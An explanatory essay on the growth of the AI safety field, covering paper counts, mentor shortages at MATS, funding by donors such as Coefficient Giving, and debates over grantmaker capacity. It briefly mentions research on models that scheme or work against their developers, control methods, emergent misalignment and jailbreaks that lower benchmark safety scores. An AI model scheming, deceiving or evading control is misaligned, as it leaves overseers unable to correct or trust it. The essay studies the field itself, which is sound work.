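*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* argues that most of the nearly 4,000 papers in its database are insubstantial. The database began with about 350 papers. Its creator then collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude read the 3,000 or so that were clearly about safety. The post blames academic careers that reward novel, much-cited papers whether or not they make a catastrophe less likely. It adds that the sheer number of papers makes the good ones harder to find.

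That is one newcomer's impression, and even if he is right that the average paper has got worse, the field could still be producing more important work. Suppose one safety paper in ten was important in 2022 and only one in fifty in 2025. Applied to the totals for the three conferences, that gives about 5 important papers in 2022 and 15 in 2025. The number of important papers would have tripled, even though someone picking papers at random would find them much less often.

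Silva complains that the catastrophes safety researchers warn about barely feature in their published work. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers deal with scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk or control (getting useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its developers).

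Much of this gap reflects where people publish. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found just nine papers on control in eight years at the three conferences it covered, while *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 22 outputs on control from a single year. Its compilers included blog posts, and selected by hand about 700 of more than 2,000 links to papers, posts and organisations. But they spent only about two hours on each entry, and admit that they mostly captured work that is easy to write up. One reader found that three outputs credited to his organisation had invented titles.

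An alternative to counting papers is to look at which methods reached deployed models. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT in 2022. Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, in December 2022 and released Claude, trained partly in this way, the following March. The gap was five years in one case and three months in the other, so adoption is a slow and irregular measure of a given year's research. It also favours methods that improve a product, as both of these did.

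Measuring adoption does at least capture work that paper counts miss. The 2025 review estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff at the AI companies work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models by training on their outputs, but it lists only 18 publications under that heading.

Another approach is to check whether later research builds on a result, usually by counting citations. ETO found an average of 28 citations for safety articles, against 16 for AI articles in general. However, researchers can build on something that turns out to be of limited use. In 2023 several teams showed that sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into simpler parts, could find recognisable concepts inside language models. The 2025 review lists 44 outputs in this line of work. In March 2025, though, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the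 method lower priority after finding that simpler tools were better at spotting harmful requests.

Decisions like that one are a kind of progress, and a count of research agendas opened and closed would record them. One agenda that clearly opened in 2025 was emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. The 2025 review lists 17 outputs on it. Closures are harder to date. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the website version, describes "pragmatic interpretability" as an alternative to reverse-engineering a model completely, but lists of that year's work still contain far more reverse-engineering. A falling share of papers doesn't necessarily mean that an agenda is closing, either. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and agency are, fell from 17.6%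 of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but the number of papers rose from 6 to about 8.

The first of the annual reviews, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, said the field had "nearly no ratchet", because researchers had no shared knowledge of which ideas others had abandoned or why. The 2025 edition partly addresses this with a "graveyard" of inactive agendas. Without such a record, newcomers can spend a year rediscovering a dead end and still publish a paper about it.

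The most direct test is whether the models behave better. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) judges that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, by several measures including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Its graphs are sketches of one person's intuitions. Stanford HAI's 2026 report found that several leading models scored well on a safety benchmark in normal use, but that every model tested did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it. Better behaviour is also hard to attribute to alignment research, since a more capable model may follow instructions better simply because it understands them better.

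## Is the field limited by mentors and senior researchers?

Far more people want to do safety research than the field's organisations will hire. Hiring managers mostly attribute this to a shortage of supervisors, since a newcomer needs an experienced researcher to suggest problems, catch mistakes and say when to give up. If the hiring managers are right, recruitment drives would help the field little in the short run, but extra time might help a good deal, because experience comes mainly with time.

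Much of the evidence comes from MATS, one of the largest fellowship programmes (months-long courses in which newcomers do research under a mentor). In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The study summarises impressions without statistics, and MATS has a stake in the subject because it asks donors to pay for training researchers.

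The interviewees thought a senior researcher could supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision fell. An organisation with money may therefore still be unable to hire more people. With nobody free to train recruits, it hires people who need very little supervision. A bad hire would waste senior researchers' scarce attention, so the organisation relies above all on recommendations from trusted researchers who have worked with the candidate. Newcomers who never find a mentor therefore miss out on references as well as training.

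Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave a similar account in an early 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Employers had told him that they needed more people and had the money to hire them, but that few candidates were good enough to justify the extra management. He believed that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. A team like that needs recruits who can soon lead others.

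### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS had carried out 31 interviews on the same subject in early 2024. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues used these interviews to sort researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda. Connectors turn theoretical ideas about AI risk into new agendas, and often start an organisation to pursue them. Amplifiers know enough to follow the research but contribute mainly by managing people and projects.

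Safety teams at AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted iterators. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators. Most of them had formed around one connector's idea and had little use for a second connector. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff needed amplifiers more. Many interviewees asked for something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors.

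yams and colleagues set out to check the common claim that research leadership is the field's main bottleneck, and found it only partly true. The claim held mostly for medium-sized organisations, and even there, skill with people often mattered more than original ideas. In the discussion below the study, one of its authors estimated that each new manager makes room for 5 to 10 more iterators. A commenter quoted Anthropic's interpretability team, which expected a lack of managers to limit its growth and considered a manager its most important vacancy.

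By late 2025 employers still mostly wanted iterators, but they put more weight on seniority, partly because AI coding tools helped senior engineers much more than junior ones. According to the later study, experienced engineers notice and fix a tool's badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite it all. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for purely technical work within two to five years. The interviews are now a year old, which is a long time for coding tools. Kidd also sees one advantage for young people, who have often used the newest tools more than anyone else.

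Predictions about which type the field will need next are less reliable. Most of the technical organisations interviewed in 2025 expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, whereas Kidd expects the greatest demand to be for amplifiers. The 2024 interviewees didn't agree about the future either. Both studies relied on existing organisations, an approach that one reader compared to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Such interviews would probably not detect a shortage of people to start new organisations.

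### Where do the fellows go?

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish research fellowships in 2026, although many of the programmes admit fewer than 3% of applicants. If 2,000 people finished and 80% of them stayed in the field, the number of technical researchers would grow from about 900 to 2,500 in a year. There is no sign that the field is growing anywhere near that fast.

A field of 900 people growing by 20 to 30% a year adds 180 to 270 people annually. If 10% also leave each year and employers replace them, there are 270 to 360 openings, or roughly one for every six to nine fellows. The true ratio should be somewhat better, because some people do several fellowships and are counted more than once, and Kidd encourages MATS applicants to try other programmes as well. Other fellows return to their degrees, or take jobs at universities and companies that McAleese's count missed.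 The rest leave the field, but nobody has tracked fellows across programmes to find out how many.

The 80% figure comes from MATS and is unlikely to hold for every programme. MATS gave it in a job advertisement, *Recruiting Lead* (2026), as the share of former fellows working in alignment, counting only those who took part before 2025. For everyone who took part before 2026, MATS now gives 75%, though some of the newer alumni may not have found a job yet. Both figures may be too high if they draw on MATS's survey of former fellows, which MATS (2026) described in an unsigned analysis of its selection data as voluntary and skewed towards successful alumni.

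Even so, 75% of the 446 people MATS had trained by the start of 2026 is about 335, equal to more than a third of the technical field. The comparison is loose because some of them work on policy or security, but the programme has clearly been a major source of researchers. Its share of the present flow is much smaller, since three cohorts the size of its summer 2026 intake would make 360 fellows a year, less than a fifth of the total. Graduates of shorter, remote or less selective programmes probably find it harder to get work.

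### Mentors and fellows at MATS

If mentors were the constraint, each would probably supervise as many fellows as possible. MATS gives the numbers for several cohorts in *Summer 2022*, *Winter 2024*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*, and for the summer 2024 cohort in *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, its profile of a former fellow.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
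| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors grew fourteenfold in four years, while the number of fellows grew fourfold, partly because mentors now share fellows. In the largest group, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere propose projects, and several may supervise the same one. Counting mentors therefore exaggerates how much supervision is available, and hours of supervision would be a better measure.

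MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. For 120 fellows over 12 weeks, that is 1,440 hours, or less than one person-year. Some mentors give more, but even at three hours a week the cohort would need only two or three person-years of supervision, which a field of 900 people can easily spare. A permanent employee is a much larger commitment, because somebody has to supervise them for years and be responsible for the quality of their work. This may be why the field can train so many more people than it employs.

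MATS also turns away many would-be mentors. For summer 2025 it received 115 applications to mentor and used 57 people. In the discussion under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd reported that the programme accepted every mentor applicant in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. He said that a committee of 20 to 40 researchers and heads of organisations largely chooses the mentors. MATS is therefore short of mentors whom this committee rates highly, and not everybody trusts its judgement. One critic in the same discussion claimed that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment and replaced them with people working on easier and less useful ones.

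Mentors also differ greatly in how many people they can take. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, an average of at least 12 a year since the programme began in 2021. A few more people like him would increase the supply of researchers more than dozens of mentors who take one fellow each.

### A model of mentor-limited growth

A simple model shows how fast the number of mentors could grow if the field trained all of them itself. Suppose each mentor trains two people a year, 80% of them stay in the field, and 20% of those who stay become mentors. Each mentor then produces 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 new mentors a year.

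The trainees cannot supervise anyone immediately. If they need L years, next year's number of mentors is this year's number plus 0.32 times the number L years ago. Once growth has settled at a steady yearly rate g, it satisfies

g × (1 + g)^L = 0.32

With a lag of four years, g is about 17%, and with a lag of two years, about 22%. Without the lag, it would be 32%.

These inputs are only illustrative. The 80% comes from MATS, and the others are guesses. In the model, 16% of all trainees become mentors. One rough check on this share is MATS's review of its winter 2023–24 cohort, which reported that 16% of fellows could found a new research organisation. The match is partly luck, since someone able to found an organisation may never do so, and many good supervisors could not found one.

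The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, starting from the version with a four-year lag.

| Change | Growth in mentors per year |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Trainees need two years instead of four | 22% |
| All trainees stay in the field | 20% |
| Each mentor trains four people a year | 26% |
| 40% of those who stay become mentors | 26% |
| 10% of those who stay become mentors | 11% |
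| 10% of mentors leave or stop mentoring each year | 11% |
| Recruits from other fields add 5% to the mentors each year | 20% |

Doubling the number of people each mentor trains, or the share who go on to mentor, has a larger effect on growth than halving the lag. Retention matters less because it is already high. The share who become mentors deserves the most attention, because nobody has measured it and plausible values give growth rates from 11 to 26%. If one in ten mentors stopped mentoring each year, perhaps to run an organisation or to work on capabilities, growth would fall by about a third.

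The technical field has probably grown by about 26% a year, faster than the 17% growth in mentors in the basic version. If both rates continued, the number of people per mentor would rise by nearly 8% a year and double in a little over nine years. This gradual increase might be hard to notice in any one year.

Some teams have grown far faster than the model allows. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, was doubling. Teams like these can't have trained their own supervisors in the time, so they must have hired experienced people from elsewhere. When those people come from another safety team, the field gains no supervisors. The model also leaves out experienced researchers who could mentor but don't. MATS must have drawn on many of them, because its number of mentors nearly doubled each year between 2022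 and 2026.

The alignment field trains its own mentors, and a new researcher takes four years to become one. The people who will begin mentoring in 2027 have therefore already had most of their training, and a recruiting drive that started now would produce no additional mentors until about 2030. If very powerful AI arrived before then, the drive would have added junior researchers without adding anyone to supervise them, whereas one more year would let another group of existing researchers become mentors.

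### Does selection reject capable people?

A shortage of mentors doesn't explain every unfilled place. Some fellowship programmes have accepted fewer people than they had room for, despite receiving many applications. In the later interviews, MATS heard that some large organisations clearly had the capacity to take more people but couldn't, because internal rules fixed staff numbers. Management could raise such a limit without adding mentors.

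AI companies also fill many safety jobs with people they already employ. The later study distinguished research from implementation, which means building safety measures into products without making them worse at other things. Companies usually give implementation jobs to their own engineers, who already know the code. The number of people available for this work depends on how many engineers a company is willing to move, and fellowships hardly affect that.

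Applications to MATS have grown faster than places. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), completed applications rose 37% a year, from 1,184 for summer 2024 to 2,210 for summer 2026, while the number of fellows rose about 15% a year. Kidd reported that the programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage).

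Choosing so few people is more worrying because applications only partly predict who will do well. In the unsigned analysis, information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but were almost unrelated to the ratings.

These correlations are weak partly because mentors rated only the people who were admitted. Most of them had presumably done well on the test, so their scores differed little. The test might still be useful for rejecting weak applicants. But when a programme has to choose among hundreds of good ones, many of its decisions are probably close to chance. It likely turns away people who would have done as well as those it admits, though nobody has followed the rejected applicants to check.

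Employers have the same difficulty with fellows. They told MATS that three months is often too short to tell whether a researcher can work alone or does well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week trials, which would let them test four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Longer trials would give better evidence about each person but use more of the supervisors' time.

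Taking more people might lower the quality of the field. A critic of Kidd's post wrote that the median MATS fellow had become worse over the last few cohorts, and that half the fellows could not explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of the program. Kidd disputed this and said that technical measures, including mentors' ratings, had consistently improved. In the unsigned analysis, average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, which supports neither view. But these ratings aren't a good test of what faster growth would do, because the summer intake grew by only about eight people between 2024 and 2025. The critic also cares mainly about strategic understanding, and suspects that newer mentors reward machine learning skill.

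### Could seniors come from other fields?

Recruiting experienced people from outside would avoid most of the four-year wait. The 2024 study suggested that an iterator from the general job market can need six months or more of extra training. Someone who has already led a machine learning group could therefore start supervising safety researchers within a year or two. Connectors are harder to recruit, because the best training for thinking about AI safety is to spend a long time doing it.

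In interviews published in 2026, 18 professionals who had tried to enter the field described a difficult process. They had an average of 15 years' experience in technology, policy, law, government and other areas. One went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, for a job managing a small team. Another, from public health, had heard more than once that government employees were too rigid for AI safety. Seven had at some point felt they could not keep trying. Five people on the hiring side, interviewed for the same study, described screening questions that used the events candidates had attended or their vocabulary to test how well they knew the AI safety community, rather than whether they could do the job.

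Employers have reasons to be cautious. One organisation had 670 applications for a single post, and another found that some candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Seven of the 18 applicants thought hiring in the field was conservative, though understandably so, and some employers would reportedly rather leave a post empty than risk choosing the wrong person. Waiting makes sense for an organisation that has plenty of time, but one that expects very powerful AI within a few years loses a good part of its remaining time whenever a post stays empty for eight months.

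These interviews provide little evidence about research supervisors. Most of the 18 interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so frustrated people are probably overrepresented. Many were also looking for work in operations, policy or management, and an experienced machine learning researcher might have a much easier time finding work. If the field selects researchers the same way, though, it is partly causing its own shortage of senior people.

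### Research managers and founders

Some of a mentor's work does not require a first-rate researcher. A research manager can keep a project on schedule, notice when a junior is stuck and help plan the next step, while the mentor concentrates on the scientific judgements. In winter 2023–24, MATS began using research managers, who met fellows weekly and reported regularly to mentors. In MATS's review, fellows from that cohort named lack of mentorship among the obstacles to an alignment career that had shrunk most during the programme, though having a mentor would have helped with that even without a research manager.

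Managers of this kind are hard to find, because employers want someone who is good with people and also has research experience. But the lack of managers still looks like the easiest part of the shortage to fix. If each manager makes room for 5 to 10 researchers, a field adding 200 researchers a year needs only 20 to 40 new managers. Management skills are common outside the field, and yams and colleagues found that organisations often succeeded in hiring amplifiers with little background in AI safety. It also helps to split the job, as Google DeepMind does between people managers and research leads, so that no one has to be good at both.

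Senior operations staff are scarce for similar reasons. An organisation without someone to run its hiring, contracts and finances may have to stop growing, even if many good researchers apply. Most training programmes select for research skill, so they produce few people for these jobs, and research usually brings more status and pay in the field than running an organisation. The field is also short of grantmakers.

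Kidd argues that the field needs more founders as well. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he writes that applications to mentor at MATS are growing 50% a year while the number of working researchers grows only 25%, and that a shortage of founders and training programmes is what holds the field back. He acknowledges that he runs such a programme and that many of his claims lack support. The 25% figure appears to come from McAleese's counts, so it isn't independent evidence about the field's growth.

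Those counts support him in one respect, because most of the growth they show after 2022 came from new organisations. If that is right, a shortage of founders would slow the field directly. About 10% of MATS's former fellows have co-founded an organisation, and the programme opened a track for founders and field-builders with its first autumn cohort (MATS, 2026). But nobody has published figures on how many capable founders there are, or how many fail for lack of help, so the evidence for a shortage is mostly anecdotal.

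One of Kidd's critics replied that the field could grow without more founders, because large organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind could absorb many more people, though the critic doubted that this would do much good. The critic wanted more new organisations, but only from founders who understand the problem well, and expected many other founders to end up selling training material to AI companies. New organisations also need experienced staff from the start. Many successful founders in the field have been researchers, so a new organisation may take a supervisor from an existing team years before it has trained a replacement.

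## How much money has the field had, and does money limit it?

The whole field of AI safety spent about $9 million in 2017. Its main funders gave about $540 million in 2025, and in mid-2026 they expected to give nearly $1.8 billion that year. The number of people in the field has grown much more slowly. Some of the largest funders now struggle to give money away fast enough, although in 2023 many people in the field thought alignment research was short of money.

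### Grants since 2017

The 2017 figure is an estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. McAleese quotes it in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he updated in January 2025. As in his headcounts, he includes only work on the dangers of advanced AI. For later years he mostly adds up the published grants of a few large funds.

| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
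|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | All spending on AI safety |
| 2019 | $40 million | Spending by the effective altruism movement |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | All spending on reducing risk from AI |
| 2023 | $80 million | Grants from three large funds |
| 2025 | $540 million | Grants from all the main funders |
| 2026 | $1.8 billion (expected) | Grants from all the main funders |

80,000 Hours made the 2019 estimate, and the philosopher Toby Ord made the one for 2020. The three funds in the 2023 row are Open Philanthropy ($46 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30 million), and the Long-Term Future Fund ($4.3 million). Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor is Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, often to individuals.

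Taken at face value, the estimates show that funding grew by 67% a year between 2017 and 2025, while technical staff grew by about 26% a year. The definitions changed over that period, but even if the 2017 figure missed half of the spending, funding would still have grown by more than 50% a year.

The next table breaks down the 2025 and 2026 totals by funder, as of mid-2026. Manifund, an online funding platform, warns in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) that such figures are often best guesses based on public information.

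| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 8 |
| Six smaller funders | $15–30M | $50–60M | 8 |

Some of the 2026 figures are uncertain. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, reported a running total that rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, and the $350 million figure doubles that increase. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large share of OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes. The $250 million figure is a guess at how much will go to AI safety, and the foundation's programme in this area also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

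Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient Giving provided about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and it also supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own small grants. Tallinn finances both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and part of a newer fund, Lightcone Commons. But most of the known overlaps involve the smaller funders, so removing all six of them would lower the 2026 total by less than 4%.

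The split between technical and other work matters much more. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the technical safety team's share as $46 million (27%) in 2024 and $157 million (45%) in 2025. If other funders divided their money as Coefficient Giving did in 2025, technical research received about $240 million of that year's $540 million.

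The $1 billion figure for 2026 is also imprecise. In the spring, a Coefficient Giving hiring call applied it to AI safety and biological risks combined. By the autumn, the organisation expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety alone, and separately listed over $150 million for biosecurity.

Grant commitments can cover several years, so they can overstate annual spending. Coefficient Giving promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy models, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Together those grants pay out about $58 million a year, or 42% of the amount promised. If they are typical, commitments of $1 billion would support about $420 million of work a year. The older figures have the same problem. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant of $11 million to the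 university centre CHAI was meant to last five years.

### Governments and AI companies

Totals for philanthropic grants exclude government spending. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The money was for policy and international coordination as well as research. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which began with about £15 million in grants for outside researchers. Coefficient Giving has since approved $160 million, roughly eight times as much, for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

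In the United States, the National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. Apart from this, McAleese estimates that universities contribute only about $1 million a year from sources other than the field's usual donors. His range is wide, from $220,000 to $64 million, because much academic work on topics such as robustness is partly relevant.

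Company spending could be larger than either. McAleese estimated it for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, by multiplying the size of each safety team by the typical salary, then doubling the result to cover taxes, offices, computing and other costs. He got $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. At the time, he put each team at 40 people or fewer.

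The same method gives very different answers with newer headcounts. McAleese estimated that each person at OpenAI and Anthropic cost $600,000 a year. At that rate, the 85 people he counted at three companies in 2025 would cost $51 million a year, and Olson's 373 would cost $224 million. Even the higher figure may be much too low, because Coefficient Giving complains that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. If the 373 cost an average of $2 million each, the total would be about $750 million. McAleese also thought his method underestimated the companies' computing costs. So in 2025 the companies may have spent anywhere from a tenth of what philanthropists gave to considerably more than they did.

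### From too little money to too much

The field has had a sudden increase in funding before, and it ended badly. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, opened in February 2022. McAleese estimates that it had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. That is an annual rate of about $60 million, not far below the roughly $70 million that Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2022.

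FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, and the fund closed. Recipients had to return many of the donations they had received in the previous three months. Some people had left their jobs to start safety projects, and more applicants were competing for the remaining money. Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants because less money was available overall.

By 2023, some people in the field had concluded that a lack of money was limiting alignment grants. Staff at Open Philanthropy reportedly blamed a shortage of people qualified to assess AI safety proposals. Both accounts could be true, because applicants of different sizes depended on different funds. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. A small grant can take nearly as much work to assess as a large one, so a well-known organisation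 might find it easier to get $1 million than an unknown researcher would to get $10,000.

Coefficient Giving has also changed its own account of what limits the work. In a March 2026 letter, its CEO wrote that by early 2025 the main limits on technical safety were funding and talent, and no longer a lack of useful research paradigms. In its hiring call a few weeks later, the organization described the main constraint on its grantmaking as "people, not funding". The CEO also wrote that Good Ventures, which provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, wanted to give faster. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

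These reversals happened within about four years. The number of experienced researchers could not have changed nearly as quickly, so views on whether money limits the field seem to have changed with the finances of a few donors.

### Does the extra money buy as much?

The clearest evidence that the field is not running out of good uses for money comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025) reports that the team tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had "stayed about the same", meaning that it had found about three times as many excellent projects as well as three times as many ordinary ones. If good uses for money were running out, the additional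 grants would have achieved less.

If that is right, the field could have used more than three times as much technical funding in 2024 as this funder gave it. But the team's judgement is weak evidence, because Jake Mendel was writing to recruit grantmakers and a drop in grant quality would have undermined his appeal. The expansion also involved few people. The team had three grant investigators in November 2025, so tripling probably meant adding two.

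The team also could not have measured impact so soon. A project funded in June may publish nothing until the following year, and learning whether anyone can build on the result takes longer. So the team must have been comparing how promising its grants looked when it made them.

A grantmaker making such a comparison could miss a substantial decline. Suppose the first $40 million has an average impact of 1 per dollar and the next $100 million an average of 0.5. The average for the whole $140 million is (40 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) / 140, or about 0.64. The new money would be only half as useful as the old, but the overall average would fall by only about a third, and nobody knows how to measure impact per dollar.

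According to the CEO's letter, better AI models had also made safety experiments more practical by 2025, and the team had published a detailed call for proposals. Both would have improved the supply of projects that year. Returns could therefore still have diminished within each year, as long as the opportunities improved between the two years. Because the team's staff and budget tripled together, its experience can't show what more money would have done without more people to find projects.

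People also disagree about what counts as "impact". In the discussion under Mendel's post, one critic argued that Coefficient Giving could fund work on what the critic saw as the hard parts of alignment, but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers understood those problems well enough. Someone with that view could accept that the team's standards stayed constant and still think much of the money went to the wrong research.

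Mendel gives a good example of how a grantmaker can create an opportunity. The researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million to try something more ambitious, and they later founded Theorem, a company that uses mathematical proof to check software. They say they probably would not have tried something so ambitious without the grant. This is one case, chosen because it went well, but it shows why counting the applications a grantmaker receives can underestimate how much money the field could use.

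### The dispute over grantmakers

Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (March 2026) that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants full time. He had regularly seen proposals that seemed good enough to fund wait too long or be rejected because nobody had time to assess them properly.

The funders in the table above had 109 staff between them, about twice Hazell's upper figure. The gap is probably mostly because the figures include different kinds of staff. The table lists 13 staff for Longview, but Longview reported having six AI grantmakers at the start of 2026. Coefficient Giving's 70 presumably include managers and support staff. Hazell's estimate rises to between 70 and 90 when he adds programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had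 little confidence in it. By his narrow count, each grantmaker would be responsible for $30 million to $60 million in 2026. The average across all 109 staff would be about $16 million.

Luke Muehlhauser, who helps lead Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy, made the strongest claim about the shortage of grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that hire, he expected, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

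He distinguishes three kinds of grantmaking: assessing proposals that arrive, renewing and expanding existing grants, and identifying a missing project and persuading somebody to start it. The third takes far more staff time per dollar. Coefficient Giving had moved towards the third, and had closed a call for proposals to free up staff time for it.

The writer Scott Alexander was not convinced, and named five organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, direct millions of dollars in grants after a month or two of investigation. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to use the same method if it works, and that the Fund is doing harm and should stop if it doesn't.

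Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons. It may want other donors so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving. It may be able to use more money well, but not as well as the next project on the funder's list. Coefficient Giving may have given it a grant recently and not have time to reassess it every few months, or the organisation may be waiting its turn. Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

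Only one of Muehlhauser's reasons, that other projects would use the money better, implies that the funder should keep it. If an organisation is only waiting to be assessed, a simpler procedure would help. But Alexander's list is also too short to settle whether money limits the field. Giving five organisations $10 million each would take $50 million, about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

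Marcus Abramovitch, another reader, doubted the shortage for a different reason. His estimate of 1,400 people in AI safety, divided among about 50 grantmakers, comes to 28 people per grantmaker. An average organisation has about ten people, so each grantmaker would handle fewer than three organisations, and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants. He added that renewing a grant to an established group should be quick.

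A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving answered that Abramovitch should have compared grantmakers with the people who could be working on AI safety if they had funding. Besides approving renewals, grantmakers help organisations recruit, revise their plans and expand. Abramovitch replied that if a field has plenty of money and too few good projects, perhaps some of its grantmakers should leave and run projects themselves.

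His ratio depends heavily on the inputs. It is between 23 and 47 with Hazell's 30 to 60 grantmakers, and 13 with the 109 staff. We can't tell from the ratio whether there are too few grantmakers, because it doesn't account for how long a good decision takes or how many proposals nobody has read. But it does make it less plausible that renewals alone could fill so many people's time.

Aaron Scher, also in the discussion, considered when a field needs more grantmakers. If money is scarce and good applicants are plentiful, a few careful grantmakers can choose among them. If money is plentiful too, funders could accept more projects with less scrutiny, though some would still want staff to screen out harmful ones. Scher thought AI safety had plenty of money but few strong applicants, so more grantmakers would help only if they could create good projects. He had seen no evidence that made him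 very confident they could.

His diagnosis fits what the funders report. Coefficient Giving writes in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most activities it would like to support attract no promising applications. The underlying shortage may therefore be of people to lead projects, much like the shortage of senior researchers. Muehlhauser thinks a grantmaker with enough time can find such people outside the field, and several of his successes came that way.

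Other critics asked why Coefficient Giving did not hire more of its applicants. It had extended the deadline for lack of applications, but one candidate later posted a rejection email that mentioned more than 1,500. Muehlhauser had explained that hiring rounds often end with too few candidates above the organisation's standard, and that managers have little time to supervise weaker ones. According to Hazell, the number of Coefficient Giving's programme staff working on catastrophic risks grew by a factor of about 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26 to 36% a year. That is similar to the growth of the alignment field and far below the growth of its funding.

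A third option was to spend less time on each grant, and Coefficient Giving has since done so. According to its autumn account, investigations are shorter and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety work, about as much as in all of 2025.

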